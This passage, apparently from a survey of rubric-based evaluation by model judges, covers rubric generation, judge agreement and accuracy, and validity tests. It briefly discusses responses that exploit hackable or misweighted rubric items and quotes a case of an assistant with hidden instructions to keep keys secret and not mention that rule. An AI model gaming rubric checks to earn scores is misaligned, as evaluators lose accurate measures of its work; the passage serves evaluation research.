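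In the last two steps, a reviewer model is given only the task and the response, not the list, which makes it less likely to repeat what the list already covers. Finally, *Rubricon* prunes the list by deleting items with an edge below −0.10 and items that another model flags as ones a weak or evasive response could satisfy. Adding and pruning can then start again.

Pruning can repair faults that the earlier steps introduced. One item in the lidocaine list required the response to be correct about the drug's status as an essential medicine "if" it mentioned it. GPT-5.2's response never mentioned the status, but the judge could only answer "yes" or "no" and failed the response anyway. The pruning step removed the item. Near-duplicates were harder to remove. The developers had models flag them, but deleting every flagged item also removed distinct ones, while deleting only the items that all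 the models flagged left duplicates behind.

### How close the lists come to experts' lists

*Rubricon* compares how its lists and experts' lists ranked responses from eight other models. The rank correlation was 0.359 for the average draft, and choosing the best of five raised it only to 0.364. The first round of adding and pruning brought it to 0.408, and the second to 0.428.

| Lists | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average | Items |
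|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.421 | 0.339 | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| All five drafts combined | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.462 | 0.367 | 0.402 | 103.2 |
| Recursive decomposition | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 | 25.4 |
| *Rubricon*, one round | 0.405 | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.371 | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| *Rubricon*, two rounds | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 | 32.3 |

These correlations are modest. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.428 means that the generated list and the expert's list put about 65% of response pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The average draft would already reach about 62%, so all the extra work adds only about three percentage points.

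A perfect correlation is not a realistic target, because several of the eight models are close enough in ability that their responses are hard to rank, and two experts writing separate lists would not agree completely either. Comparing *Rubricon* with other methods is more useful. It does better than recursive decomposition on all four benchmarks, but the estimates for ProfBench and ACE are imprecise because they have only 28 and 80 tasks, respectively. Combining the five unedited drafts does nearly as well as one round of refinement, but gives the judge about four times as many items to check.

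GPT-5.1 did worse when it worked as an agent and chose its own procedure. Its lists averaged 0.318, below even the average draft. The lists from OpenRubrics averaged 0.167, but a much smaller model wrote them from the prompt alone. *Rubricon*'s writer also had the sample responses and, for PRBench, an expert's step-by-step reasoning, so its result doesn't show how well it would do with only the prompt.

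*Rubricon*'s lists helped more in training than lists from recursive decomposition. On physicians' lists for unseen HealthBench questions, Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.739 after training with *Rubricon*'s lists and 0.708 after training with the others. The advantage remained when two other judges scored the same responses.

### Whether the stronger model's answers are better

Recursive decomposition and *Rubricon* both assume that the stronger model's responses are better. This is reasonable on average, since GPT-5.1 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. But both methods apply the assumption to individual items, and a response that is better overall may not be better on every item.

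In the earlier savings question, the user gave no interest rate. Suppose GPT-5.1 assumes a rate without saying so in four of its five responses, while the weak model asks for the rate in two of its three. The item "Tells the user that the question gives no interest rate" then has an edge of 0.20 − 0.67 = −0.47, and *Rubricon* would delete it. A misleading response that assumes a rate without saying so could then get full marks on the final list.

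Because there are so few samples, a single lapse by the stronger model, GPT-5.1, can also remove an important safety check. If seven of the eight responses give the right emergency number and one from GPT-5.1 leaves it out, the item's edge is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, which is low enough for the item to be deleted.

One of *Rubricon*'s examples illustrates this assumption. A user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. The steps that add items introduced one against stating with certainty that the condition is, or isn't, anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. This item counted against a response by Claude Sonnet 4.6, "what you're describing is anaphylaxis", and in favor of one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, "could be anaphylaxis". *Rubricon* deleted the item as misaligned. After this and the other deletions, the correlation with the physicians' list rose from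 0.420 to 0.925.

Firm wording may well be better in an emergency, and the physicians' list had no item on certainty. But if strong models are generally more assertive than weak ones, the same rule will delete items that reward justified doubt. In this example, pruning also removed an item against risky advice, such as telling the friend to walk or exercise. The developers argue that future responses are unlikely to contain such flaws, but a response that did might lose no points.

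The choice of models can also favor GPT-5.1's own habits. GPT-5.1 drafts the items after reading its own responses, and an item gets a high edge if those responses usually meet it and the weak model's don't. If GPT-5.1 tends to end with a question and Llama, the weak model, doesn't, an item requiring a closing question would get a high edge even if users didn't care about it. The agreement with experts' lists suggests that such items don't dominate, but the small gain from choosing the draft with the highest average edge suggests that edge is a weak sign of quality.

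Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, appropriate uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend turning the filter off for these qualities or checking items against several strong models. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review the generated lists. Reviewers should see the deleted items as well as the final list, or they may miss that a sound requirement has been removed.

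## How reliably judges apply the items

A list is reliable to the extent that different judges, or the same judge on repeated attempts, reach the same verdicts with it. It is valid to the extent that its scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. A list can be perfectly reliable and still have poor validity. For example, ten judges using the naive list for the savings question could all give full marks to the misleading response that assumed 3% without saying so.

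A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so researchers test accuracy separately from consistency. They have people decide whether each response meets an item, then compare the judge's verdicts with theirs.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree. But two judges that say "yes" to nearly everything will agree often even if neither reads the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

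$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its usual share of "yes" verdicts at random. Complete agreement gives a value of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two judges each give 100 verdicts and disagree on ten, five in each direction.

| Items | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
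|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them met | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Most of them met | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the second row, each judge says "yes" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa can therefore be low because most responses pass the items, not because the judges are careless. For this reason, Lee, Kim and colleagues reported plain agreement when people checked the quality of CheckEval's questions and nearly always answered "yes".

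Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it can also count ratings that are close on a scale as partial agreement.

Current judges can be very consistent. GPT-5 mini, the judge in *Rubricon*, agreed with itself on 97.2% of items over eight runs, with a kappa of 0.943. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, collected nine model judgments on each of 39,698 response-item pairs. Two judgments of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836. Two people labeled 852 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 89.6% of them. A single model judgment agreed with one of the people about as often, on 89.9%.

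### Yes/no questions compared with rating scales

The best-known evidence that checklists make judges more consistent comes from CheckEval (Lee, Kim and colleagues, final version November 2025). Twelve judge models assessed summaries and conversational replies for qualities such as coherence and relevance. They either rated each quality on a scale, using G-Eval, or answered CheckEval's yes/no questions about it. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters.

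| Judges | Summaries, scale | Summaries, checklist | Conversations, scale | Conversations, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Large open models (70–123 billion parameters) | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Medium open models (22–32 billion) | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Small open models (7–9 billion) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Three GPT-4 models | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

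Agreement rose in every group of judges, though small models still agreed poorly. Among all 12 judges, alpha rose by 0.39 on both tasks, but Fleiss' kappa rose by 0.29 on summaries and only 0.11 on conversations. The gain of 0.45 in the paper's abstract appears to be the average rise in alpha over all the groups, including one made up of the judges that best matched human ratings.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tried a third task, judging whether news summaries were factually consistent with the original articles. Alpha for all 12 judges rose from 0.22 to 0.41 on one set of articles and from 0.29 to 0.34 on another.

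When judges agreed more with each other, their ratings usually matched human ratings more closely. On conversations, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.64, but Mistral Small's fell from 0.58 to 0.47. People also disagree on some yes/no questions. When three people each answered about 10,000 questions on the relevance of 100 summaries, their agreement (kappa) was 0.53.

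### How often judges get an item right

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 verdicts, each on whether one response met one item. People had written or checked the items, and the responses came from real models. Four judge models first marked all the items on each list at once, and the researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed. The four then marked the remaining items one at a time. Items on which they now agreed became the easy set of 2,034 verdicts. For the rest, two reasoning models read the four judges' arguments, and the 1,452 verdicts on which those two agreed became the hard set.

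The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every item as met scores 50%.

GPT-4o, a common judge in older benchmarks, scored 84.41% on the easy set but only 55.97% on the hard set, barely above chance. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65% on the hard set, GPT-5.1 72.28% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.04%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.81%, but it was one of the two models that settled the labels.

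The judges had already disagreed on every item in the test, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary checklists. The labels are also uncertain. People who checked 160 of them from both sets agreed with 85.0%, so small differences between the top judges mean little.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) tests newer judges against human labels. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 verdicts on long research reports and on records of AI agents writing code. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The last row shows how well people's separate labels matched the final labels, which the researchers settled by rechecking disagreements.

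| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge on each task applied the items about as well as a person did. However, the researchers had removed items that were ambiguous, were subjective or combined several requirements, and real lists contain all three kinds.

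A common mistake is to pass a response that meets only part of a requirement. In an example based on a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions to keep passwords and keys secret and not to mention this rule. A user asked for a key, and the assistant refused, citing the rule. The checklist item was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered "yes" because the key had stayed secret.

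Judges also make the opposite mistake of adding requirements, as in the earlier example about filters for finding code on GitHub. A judge's strictness also varies with the task. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory in coding records but accepted near misses in research reports. Telling judges to be strict doesn't always help. On coding records, this instruction raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

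### One item at a time or the whole list

A judge can mark all the items in one pass or consider each separately, and it can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Pan, Lin and colleagues compared all four combinations on part of their data, again using balanced accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 60.95 | 63.40 |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.90 | 70.44 |
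| One item at a time, verdicts only | 68.95 | 75.47 |
| One item at a time, with reasoning | 77.38 | 82.17 |

Reasoning added 7 to 9 points, and judging items separately added 7 to 12. The second gain is probably overstated, because the researchers kept only items on which whole-list judging had produced disagreement and took the easy labels from verdicts on single items. Both choices favor judging items separately.

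Other tests suggest that the benefit of judging items separately depends on the material. Lee, Kim and colleagues found no noticeable difference in a pilot for CheckEval, whose texts are short. On RuVerBench, judging several items together had small, mixed effects for research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens. Coding records average about 49,000 tokens, and every judge tested did worse on them when given four or five items at once, often by more than 10 points. Grouping items can therefore save money when responses are short, but it is better to judge them separately when the evidence is scattered through a long record.

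The method also affects how much scores depend on the judge. Pan, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 235B score the same responses from one small model. When the judges marked whole lists without reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they marked each item separately, with reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Even a 12-point gap is larger than many differences between competing models, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

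### Correct lists, wrong conclusions

A judge can mark the items correctly and still choose the wrong response. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found this when they gave judges the experts' lists from *RubricBench*. Even with these lists, the best judge chose wrongly in about 15% of pairs. They describe four kinds of failure and give one example of each.

A judge may notice that a response fails a binding requirement but let other merits outweigh the failure. In one case, a user needed code to keep randomly placed planets far enough apart. The checklist required a complete replacement for the function that generates the planets, so that the user could paste it in. Response A supplied the whole function. Response B supplied only a patch and a separate alternative that arranged the planets on a grid. The judge noted that B lacked a complete version, yet chose B because it explained the problem better.

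In the second, a judge weights the items differently from how the experts intended. The list for one request required a screenplay and a real National Football League (NFL) quarterback. The judge found that both responses failed the NFL item and chose the one that met four of the five items. This is a weak example because an equal-weight checklist works by counting items. If one item should decide the outcome, the list's writer has to mark it as binding.

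The third failure is inventing a tie-breaker, as in the earlier case of two answers about hydration that both met every item. The fourth concerns requests that nobody can fulfill as worded. Judges find it hard to reward a justified refusal, or to reject both responses when neither is acceptable. The case about converting SQL queries illustrates only the reluctance to reject both, since neither response was a refusal. The judge chose code that compiled even though the conversion was missing.

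An evaluator can prevent much of this by having the judge mark the items and using a program to compute the verdict from those marks. The program can rank any response that fails a binding item below one that meets it, report ties as ties, and return "neither" when both responses fail. Under this rule, A would win the planet case however well B explained the problem. The rule does not help if the judge marks the binding item incorrectly.

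### What repeated votes can correct

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes, but it also makes the judge's usual verdict more likely when that verdict is wrong. If a judge is right about an item 80% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16% of the time.

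On RuVerBench, most of the gain from repeated voting came within three to five votes, but a close decision may need more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of 29 tasks, the majority needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50. The majority of 50 shows only what that judge usually decides.

Using several different models can correct one model's biases if the others don't share them, but the gains are often small. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine judgments agreed with the two human reviewers 92.4% and 89.7% of the time, only about one point more than a single judgment did. On the disputed items that Pan, Lin and colleagues had people label, a majority of four models was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best single model, because the weaker models outvoted it too often.

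Studies disagree about how often judges make the same mistakes. On RuVerBench, the errors of the three leading judges overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both judges made, these figures are higher than chance would produce. Two independent judges that each got 8% of items wrong would share about 4% of their combined errors.

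*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found much more overlap in judges' errors. One of its judges, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When Jev was confident and wrong, 96.0% of the verdicts from three ordinary language models matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Using more reasoning or more expensive models did not change the pattern.

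The type of item may explain much of the difference. RuVerBench uses yes/no items with the ambiguous ones removed, while most items in the Jev study are ratings on ordered levels. In all seven collections with such ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. For one collection of assistant replies, a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human raters. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric left out, in which case adding judges would strengthen the agreement among them without bringing their ratings closer to the human ones.

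### What certainty weights can correct

The certainty weights described earlier, from *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (October 2026), depend on how far the judge's answers to six wordings of an item are from unanimous. If five of the six answers are "yes", the verdict is "yes" and its distance from unanimity is 1/6. The method compares this distance with those of earlier verdicts whose correct answers are known:

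$$\text{weight} = \frac{1 + \text{number of earlier verdicts with } s_i \ge s}{N + 1}$$

Here $s$ is the new verdict's distance from unanimity, $s_i$ is the distance between the average answer to an earlier item and its correct answer, and $N$ is the number of earlier verdicts. Suppose four of six answers are "yes", so $s$ is 1/3, and 300 of 2,000 earlier verdicts were at least that far from the correct answer. The weight is 301/2,001, or about 0.15. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

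If all six answers agree, $s$ is 0 and the weight before rescaling is 1, even when all six are wrong. The method therefore cannot detect a mistake the judge makes consistently. Its mathematical guarantee is that, if the earlier verdicts are representative of the new ones, at most 10% of verdicts will be correct and still have a weight of 0.1 or less. The guarantee does not limit how often a wrong verdict gets a high weight.

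The table gives the share of *RubricBench* pairs in which the score favored the better response, with half credit for ties.

| Judge | Experts' lists, equal weights | Six-way vote, equal weights | Certainty weights | Generated lists, equal weights | Generated lists, certainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.802 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.538 | 0.551 |
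| GLM 5.3 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.558 | 0.569 |

Voting alone made almost no difference here. Weighting items by the judge's certainty added 1.5 to 2.8 points with the experts' lists, but only 1.1 to 1.4 points with the generated lists, whose results stayed close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If a list requires a software library that the user never asked for, a judge can be certain that a response doesn't use it, so that item keeps its full weight in the score.

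## How a checklist is validated

A checklist that judges apply reliably can still give misleading scores, so its validity has to be tested separately. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with model judges, borrows a definition from the social sciences under which a measurement is valid when people can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of a clearly defined concept. An evaluator therefore has to define the concept first. For example, a checklist for medical replies could be a valid measure of whether doctors would endorse them but not of whether patients would enjoy reading them.

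Nobody can observe quality directly, so every test compares the checklist with a proxy for it. The table gives the main tests, from least to most informative.

| Test | What researchers compare | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with expert items | The content of two lists | Whether the shared items affect any score |
| Agreement with human preferences | The response the list favors and the one people prefer | Whether the list favors it for the right reason |
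| Correlation of scores | The scores that two lists give the same responses | Whether a response that improves on one list improves on the other |
| Expert ratings of each item | Each item and the experts' view of whether it is essential | Whether the list lacks an item |
| Deliberate changes to responses | Scores before and after a known change | Whether such changes occur in practice |

### Overlap with expert items

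When experts have already written a list for the same request, the cheapest test is to count how many of their items a generated list contains. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expert items with a match}}{\text{all expert items}} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{generated items without a match}}{\text{all generated items}}$$

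Two items match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. An item on general quality, for example, doesn't match one on the use of headings. A model decides which items match, and it agreed with a person 79% of the time on a sample of 200.

| Method | Average number of items | Recall | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
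| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval has the highest recall, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to the fact that it starts from dimensions that people chose. The three methods with the highest recall also produce the longest checklists, and a longer checklist has more chances of a match.

"Hallucination rate" is a misleading name because an item can be missing from the experts' list and still be correct. For the earlier question about savings of 120,000, the experts' list and the anticipating list each have three items, but they share only the item on pointing out the missing interest rate. The anticipating list's item on correct arithmetic has no counterpart. Its item on giving the user a way to get the right amount is broader than the experts' item on asking for the rate, because a response can also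 pass by giving a formula. The anticipating list therefore has a recall of 1/3 and a hallucination rate of 2/3, even though it also gives the misleading response the lowest score.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues used a similar measure, combining recall with the share of generated items that match. It was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar two items were, and as low as 0.1 when one item had to logically imply the other. A single score therefore means little, though comparing two methods under the same matching rule can still be useful.

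Measuring a checklist by its overlap with human-written ones may partly reward imitation. In *RubricRAG*, versions that reasoned before writing their lists matched human lists less closely than versions that didn't. Reasoning may have produced worse items, or only items less like the ones people write, and a similarity score can't distinguish the two.

A stricter version of the test works better for lists with specific content. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) generate lists for questions in financial research and count an expert's item as covered only if the generated item states the same expected value. An item that requires the right ratio for the wrong year would not count. This can catch factual mistakes in a generated list, as long as the experts' figures are correct.

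### Agreement with human preferences

A list can have few items in common with an expert's and still favor the better response. To test this, researchers need pairs of responses where people have already chosen the better one. RubricBench has 1,147 such pairs, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took from existing collections. They kept a pair if it was difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The request has several requirements, some of them implied. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't say so.
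- The worse response looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting, or sounds more confident.
- The final answer alone doesn't settle which response is better, and judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they compared the pair.

Two experts each wrote a checklist for every request, working independently and without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Most of the final lists have four to six items. Each judge then chose between the responses with no list, with a list it had written itself, and with the experts' list. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven judges.

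| Judge | No list | Generated list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro's own checklist raised its accuracy by 3.1 points, and the experts' checklist raised it by another 22.1. The judge and the pairs were the same each time, so the difference comes from the lists. The gap was largest on safety requests, where judges chose correctly in 25% to 39% of pairs with generated lists and 89% to 95% with human-written ones. This fits the reversed verdicts described earlier, in which generated lists penalized a justified refusal.

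Generating more lists didn't help. GPT-4o mini was right 48.0% of the time with four generated lists and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two items drawn at random from the experts' lists and 85.3% with eight.

### How far to trust the gap

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges, so these percentages don't show how well judges do on ordinary requests. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 ordinary pairs, and a filter keeps 8 of those 80 and 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. The judge then scores 50% on the filtered pairs, although it hasn't changed. Such filtering probably explains why DeepSeek V3.2 scored 38.8% without a list, well below guessing.

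The same filtering may widen the gap between generated and human lists. One of the three filters selected pairs on which judge models reasoned badly, and a judge that misunderstands a request is likely to repeat the mistake in its own list. On easier pairs, an expert's list has fewer mistakes to correct. The gap still shows that the experts' lists contained information the judges lacked.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that nearly closed the gap without using any human-written lists, so the gap is not a fixed limit on what models can write. The system compares preferred and rejected responses from about 36,600 training examples and builds a shared bank of items that separate them. It then finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, has a model write tempting but worse responses to the same requests, and derives new items from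 these responses. For a new request, it selects six items from the bank without seeing any responses. With these items, GPT-OSS-120B as the judge chose correctly in 82.8% of RubricBench pairs, compared with 83.1% with the experts' lists and 59.0% with lists it wrote itself.

The system reuses these items across requests, so they are mostly general. Six well-chosen general items therefore did about as well as a list written for each request, at least for choosing between two responses. The exception was safety, where the general items scored 83.8% and the experts' lists scored 92.5%. The training examples came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed examples that shared 13 consecutive words or word parts with a test item, but their system could still have learned the habits of HelpSteer3's annotators.

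In any preference test, a checklist can favor the right response for the wrong reason. The worse response in RubricBench is often much longer, so the item "Is the response under 300 words?" might do fairly well there without measuring anything users care about. Results also depend on how researchers treat close calls. *Rubricon* counts a RubricBench comparison only if the two scores differ by more than 0.10. This left 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons for its own checklists and 2,133 for those from OpenRubrics, so the two methods' results cover different sets of pairs.

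### Correlation of scores

A preference test checks only whether a checklist picks the preferred response in each pair. Researchers who have an expert's checklist can run a stricter test by scoring many responses with both checklists and measuring how closely the scores agree, as *Rubricon* does. But the scores can agree closely even when the checklists cover different things, if some of the responses are better in every respect.

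Suppose an expert's list has four items on medical facts and a generated list has four on style.

| Response | Style items met | Medical items met |
|---|---|---|
| From a weak model | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| From an average model | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| From a strong model | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| From the strong model, after improving its style | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The correlation is perfect on the first three responses because the stronger models are better at both medicine and style. The last row shows that a response can improve on one list without improving on the other. Skalnes and colleagues also found that the correlation depends on which models supply the responses.

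They also tested physicians' replies as examples of good responses. For a bad response, they used a method from *RubricRAG*, in which a model is told to satisfy the list for an unrelated question. The experts' lists scored the physician's reply above the bad response only about 60% of the time. The physicians may have left out things that the lists reward, or the bad responses may not have been very bad. When eight models wrote responses under the same instruction, those responses failed only 9% to 37% of the expert items that the models' ordinary responses had met.

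It is better to test a checklist on work whose quality is known. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, people made two to four versions of the slides for each of 30 tasks, with different amounts of the work done. The researchers checked whether the checklists' scores fell in the expected range, then fixed the problems they found before testing any models.

*RubricCraft* (2026) tests its checklists on spreadsheet tasks, where a benchmark supplies the correct values. A judge using these checklists passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for checklists that the same model wrote in a simpler way. It also failed less of the nearly complete work, 2.4% compared with 6.6%. Part of the improvement came from recalculating each spreadsheet before grading so that the judge could read the computed values, which made wrong outputs pass about a third less often. However, in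 an audit prompted by the checklists, the benchmark's reference answer was judged wrong on 11 of 19 tasks.

### Asking experts about each item

A generated item that no expert wrote may still be a good one. To find out, researchers can show it to experts and ask whether it is essential. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarize their answers in 1975, the *content validity ratio*:

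$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts and $n_e$ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call it essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. Suppose five experts rate the earlier rubric for a kitchen burn.

| Item | Experts who call it essential | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 1.0 |
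| Explains when to see a doctor | 4 | 0.6 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn (penalty) | 3 | 0.2 |
| Uses plain words | 1 | −0.6 |

The rubric's average ratio is 0.3. A positive ratio means that most of the experts call an item essential, but *Development of a survey form through Delphi study about adverse events* warns that a majority can arise by chance. If five experts each voted by coin toss, at least three would say "essential" 50% of the time, at least four 19%, and all five 3%. So only a unanimous vote is convincing at the usual 5% level. This fits Lawshe's suggested minimum of 0.99 for five or six raters, cited in *Developing and validating a HEalthCare NAvigation Competency (HECNAC) Scale for refugees*. By that standard, only the item on cooling the burn clearly belongs in the rubric. With 13 experts, ten "essential" votes would be enough to keep an item.

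The ratio can't reveal a missing item, because the experts rate only what is on the list. They may also call an item essential because its topic matters, without noticing that the item gives the wrong dose.

### Damaging lists on purpose

If such ratings measure the quality of a list, they should fall when someone makes the list worse. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, by researchers at Snorkel AI, tests this by damaging good lists in known ways. It builds on RIFT, a classification of rubric faults that the same group first published in April 2026. Experts developed RIFT by writing 255 critiques of 85 lists, then revising categories proposed by a model over four rounds. The original version listed eight faults, and the revision lists nine. It separates misaligned items from rigid ones, adds faulty weights, and drops a category for lists that don't separate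 good responses from bad.

The table applies each fault to the burn rubric. The examples are invented.

| Fault | What happens to the rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | The item on cooling becomes "Gives suitable advice on cooling" |
| Ungrounded verification | It becomes "Gives the correct cooling time", with no time stated |
| Bundled item | It becomes "Tells the user to cool the burn and explains when to see a doctor" |
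| Missing item | It disappears |
| Rigid item | It requires the advice to be in a numbered list |
| Redundant item | The rubric gains "Advises holding the burn under a running tap" |
| Hackable item | It becomes "Mentions water at least three times" |
| Misaligned item | It becomes "Explains how to prevent kitchen burns" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Cooling the burn earns 1 point and plain words earn 5 |

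The researchers started with 60 lists written by human experts, half for professional tasks and half for command-line work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each of the first eight faults to half of the items in every list, which produced 480 damaged lists. For 15 of the tasks, it also made two more versions for each fault, one with a quarter of the items damaged and one with three-quarters, which brought the total to 720. GPT-5.5 took 17 measurements of each list, including the average content validity ratio, the number of items, how relevant the items were, and how much they overlapped.

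The researchers then used a simple statistical classifier to identify the fault in each list from the changes in these measurements. It was right for 75.0% of the 480 lists, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. It most often confused subjective items with ungrounded ones and misaligned items with rigid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 named the fault correctly 56.7% of the time after reading the list.

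This comparison is unfair to Claude. The classifier received the difference between each damaged list and its undamaged original, and had learned from labeled examples for other tasks. Claude saw only the list and the task, and could also answer that nothing was wrong. Someone checking a new list has no undamaged original either. The paper acknowledges that using the measurements in practice would require norms for what a sound list looks like.

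Some of the faults were also easy to detect by counting items. Deleting items shortened the lists by 7.3 items on average, duplicating items lengthened them by 7.3, and bundling items shortened them by 3.9. A classifier that identified these three faults from the count alone and guessed among the other five would be right half the time.

Claude called only 18% of the undamaged lists sound, but some of its complaints may have been correct, because the researchers had assumed that the experts' lists had no faults. Other evidence does suggest that models are poor at naming faults by reading. When Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for the original RIFT faults in medical rubrics, the average agreement (kappa) on which items had a given fault was between 0.08 and 0.30. The same models' agreement on whether a response met an item was much higher, at 0.74 to 0.88.

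Making half of the items hackable lowered the average content validity ratio by 0.70, and rigid and misaligned items lowered it too. The ratio fell further as more items were damaged, so it could help a writer choose between two drafts of the same checklist. Ungrounded items, which matter most when the judge lacks knowledge, hardly changed any measurement.

### Weights that run backward

A checklist can fail because of its weights alone, and rewriting the items' text does not fix that. One of the paper's examples is a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. A badly weighted checklist gives 5 points each for the right file name, a reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the correct recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15/16, or 0.94.

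To look for this fault in real lists, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each item's weight and its content validity ratio. The correlation is close to 1 if experts give the most points to the most essential items. In 12 of the 60 lists, every item had the same ratio, so the correlation could not be calculated. Among the other 48, the average correlation was 0.195. It was negative in 10 lists, meaning that less essential items tended to have more weight.

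However, GPT-5.5 rated these items in place of human experts. For each task, it invented five expert profiles from the instructions and answered as each of them. For a review of emergency heart care, the panel included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. Lawshe's thresholds don't apply to these ratings because five answers from one model are not independent opinions. When three other models repeated part of the rating, the ratios fell in the same way for damaged items, so the drop doesn't depend on GPT-5.5, but human experts might still disagree. Where the panel and a list's human author rank the items differently, the author may be right.

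Chance could also produce about this many negative values, because the lists averaged about 15 items and a weak correlation is hard to measure with so few. If the true correlation were 0.195 in every list, about 11 of the 48 would be expected to come out negative. The stronger finding is that the experts' weights correlated only weakly with the simulated panel's ratings.

### Changing the responses

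The tests so far compare items, choices or scores on existing responses. Deliberately changing a response gives more direct evidence, because a valid checklist's score should change when the response's quality does. The planted medical errors described earlier tested this, and most of them left the score unchanged.

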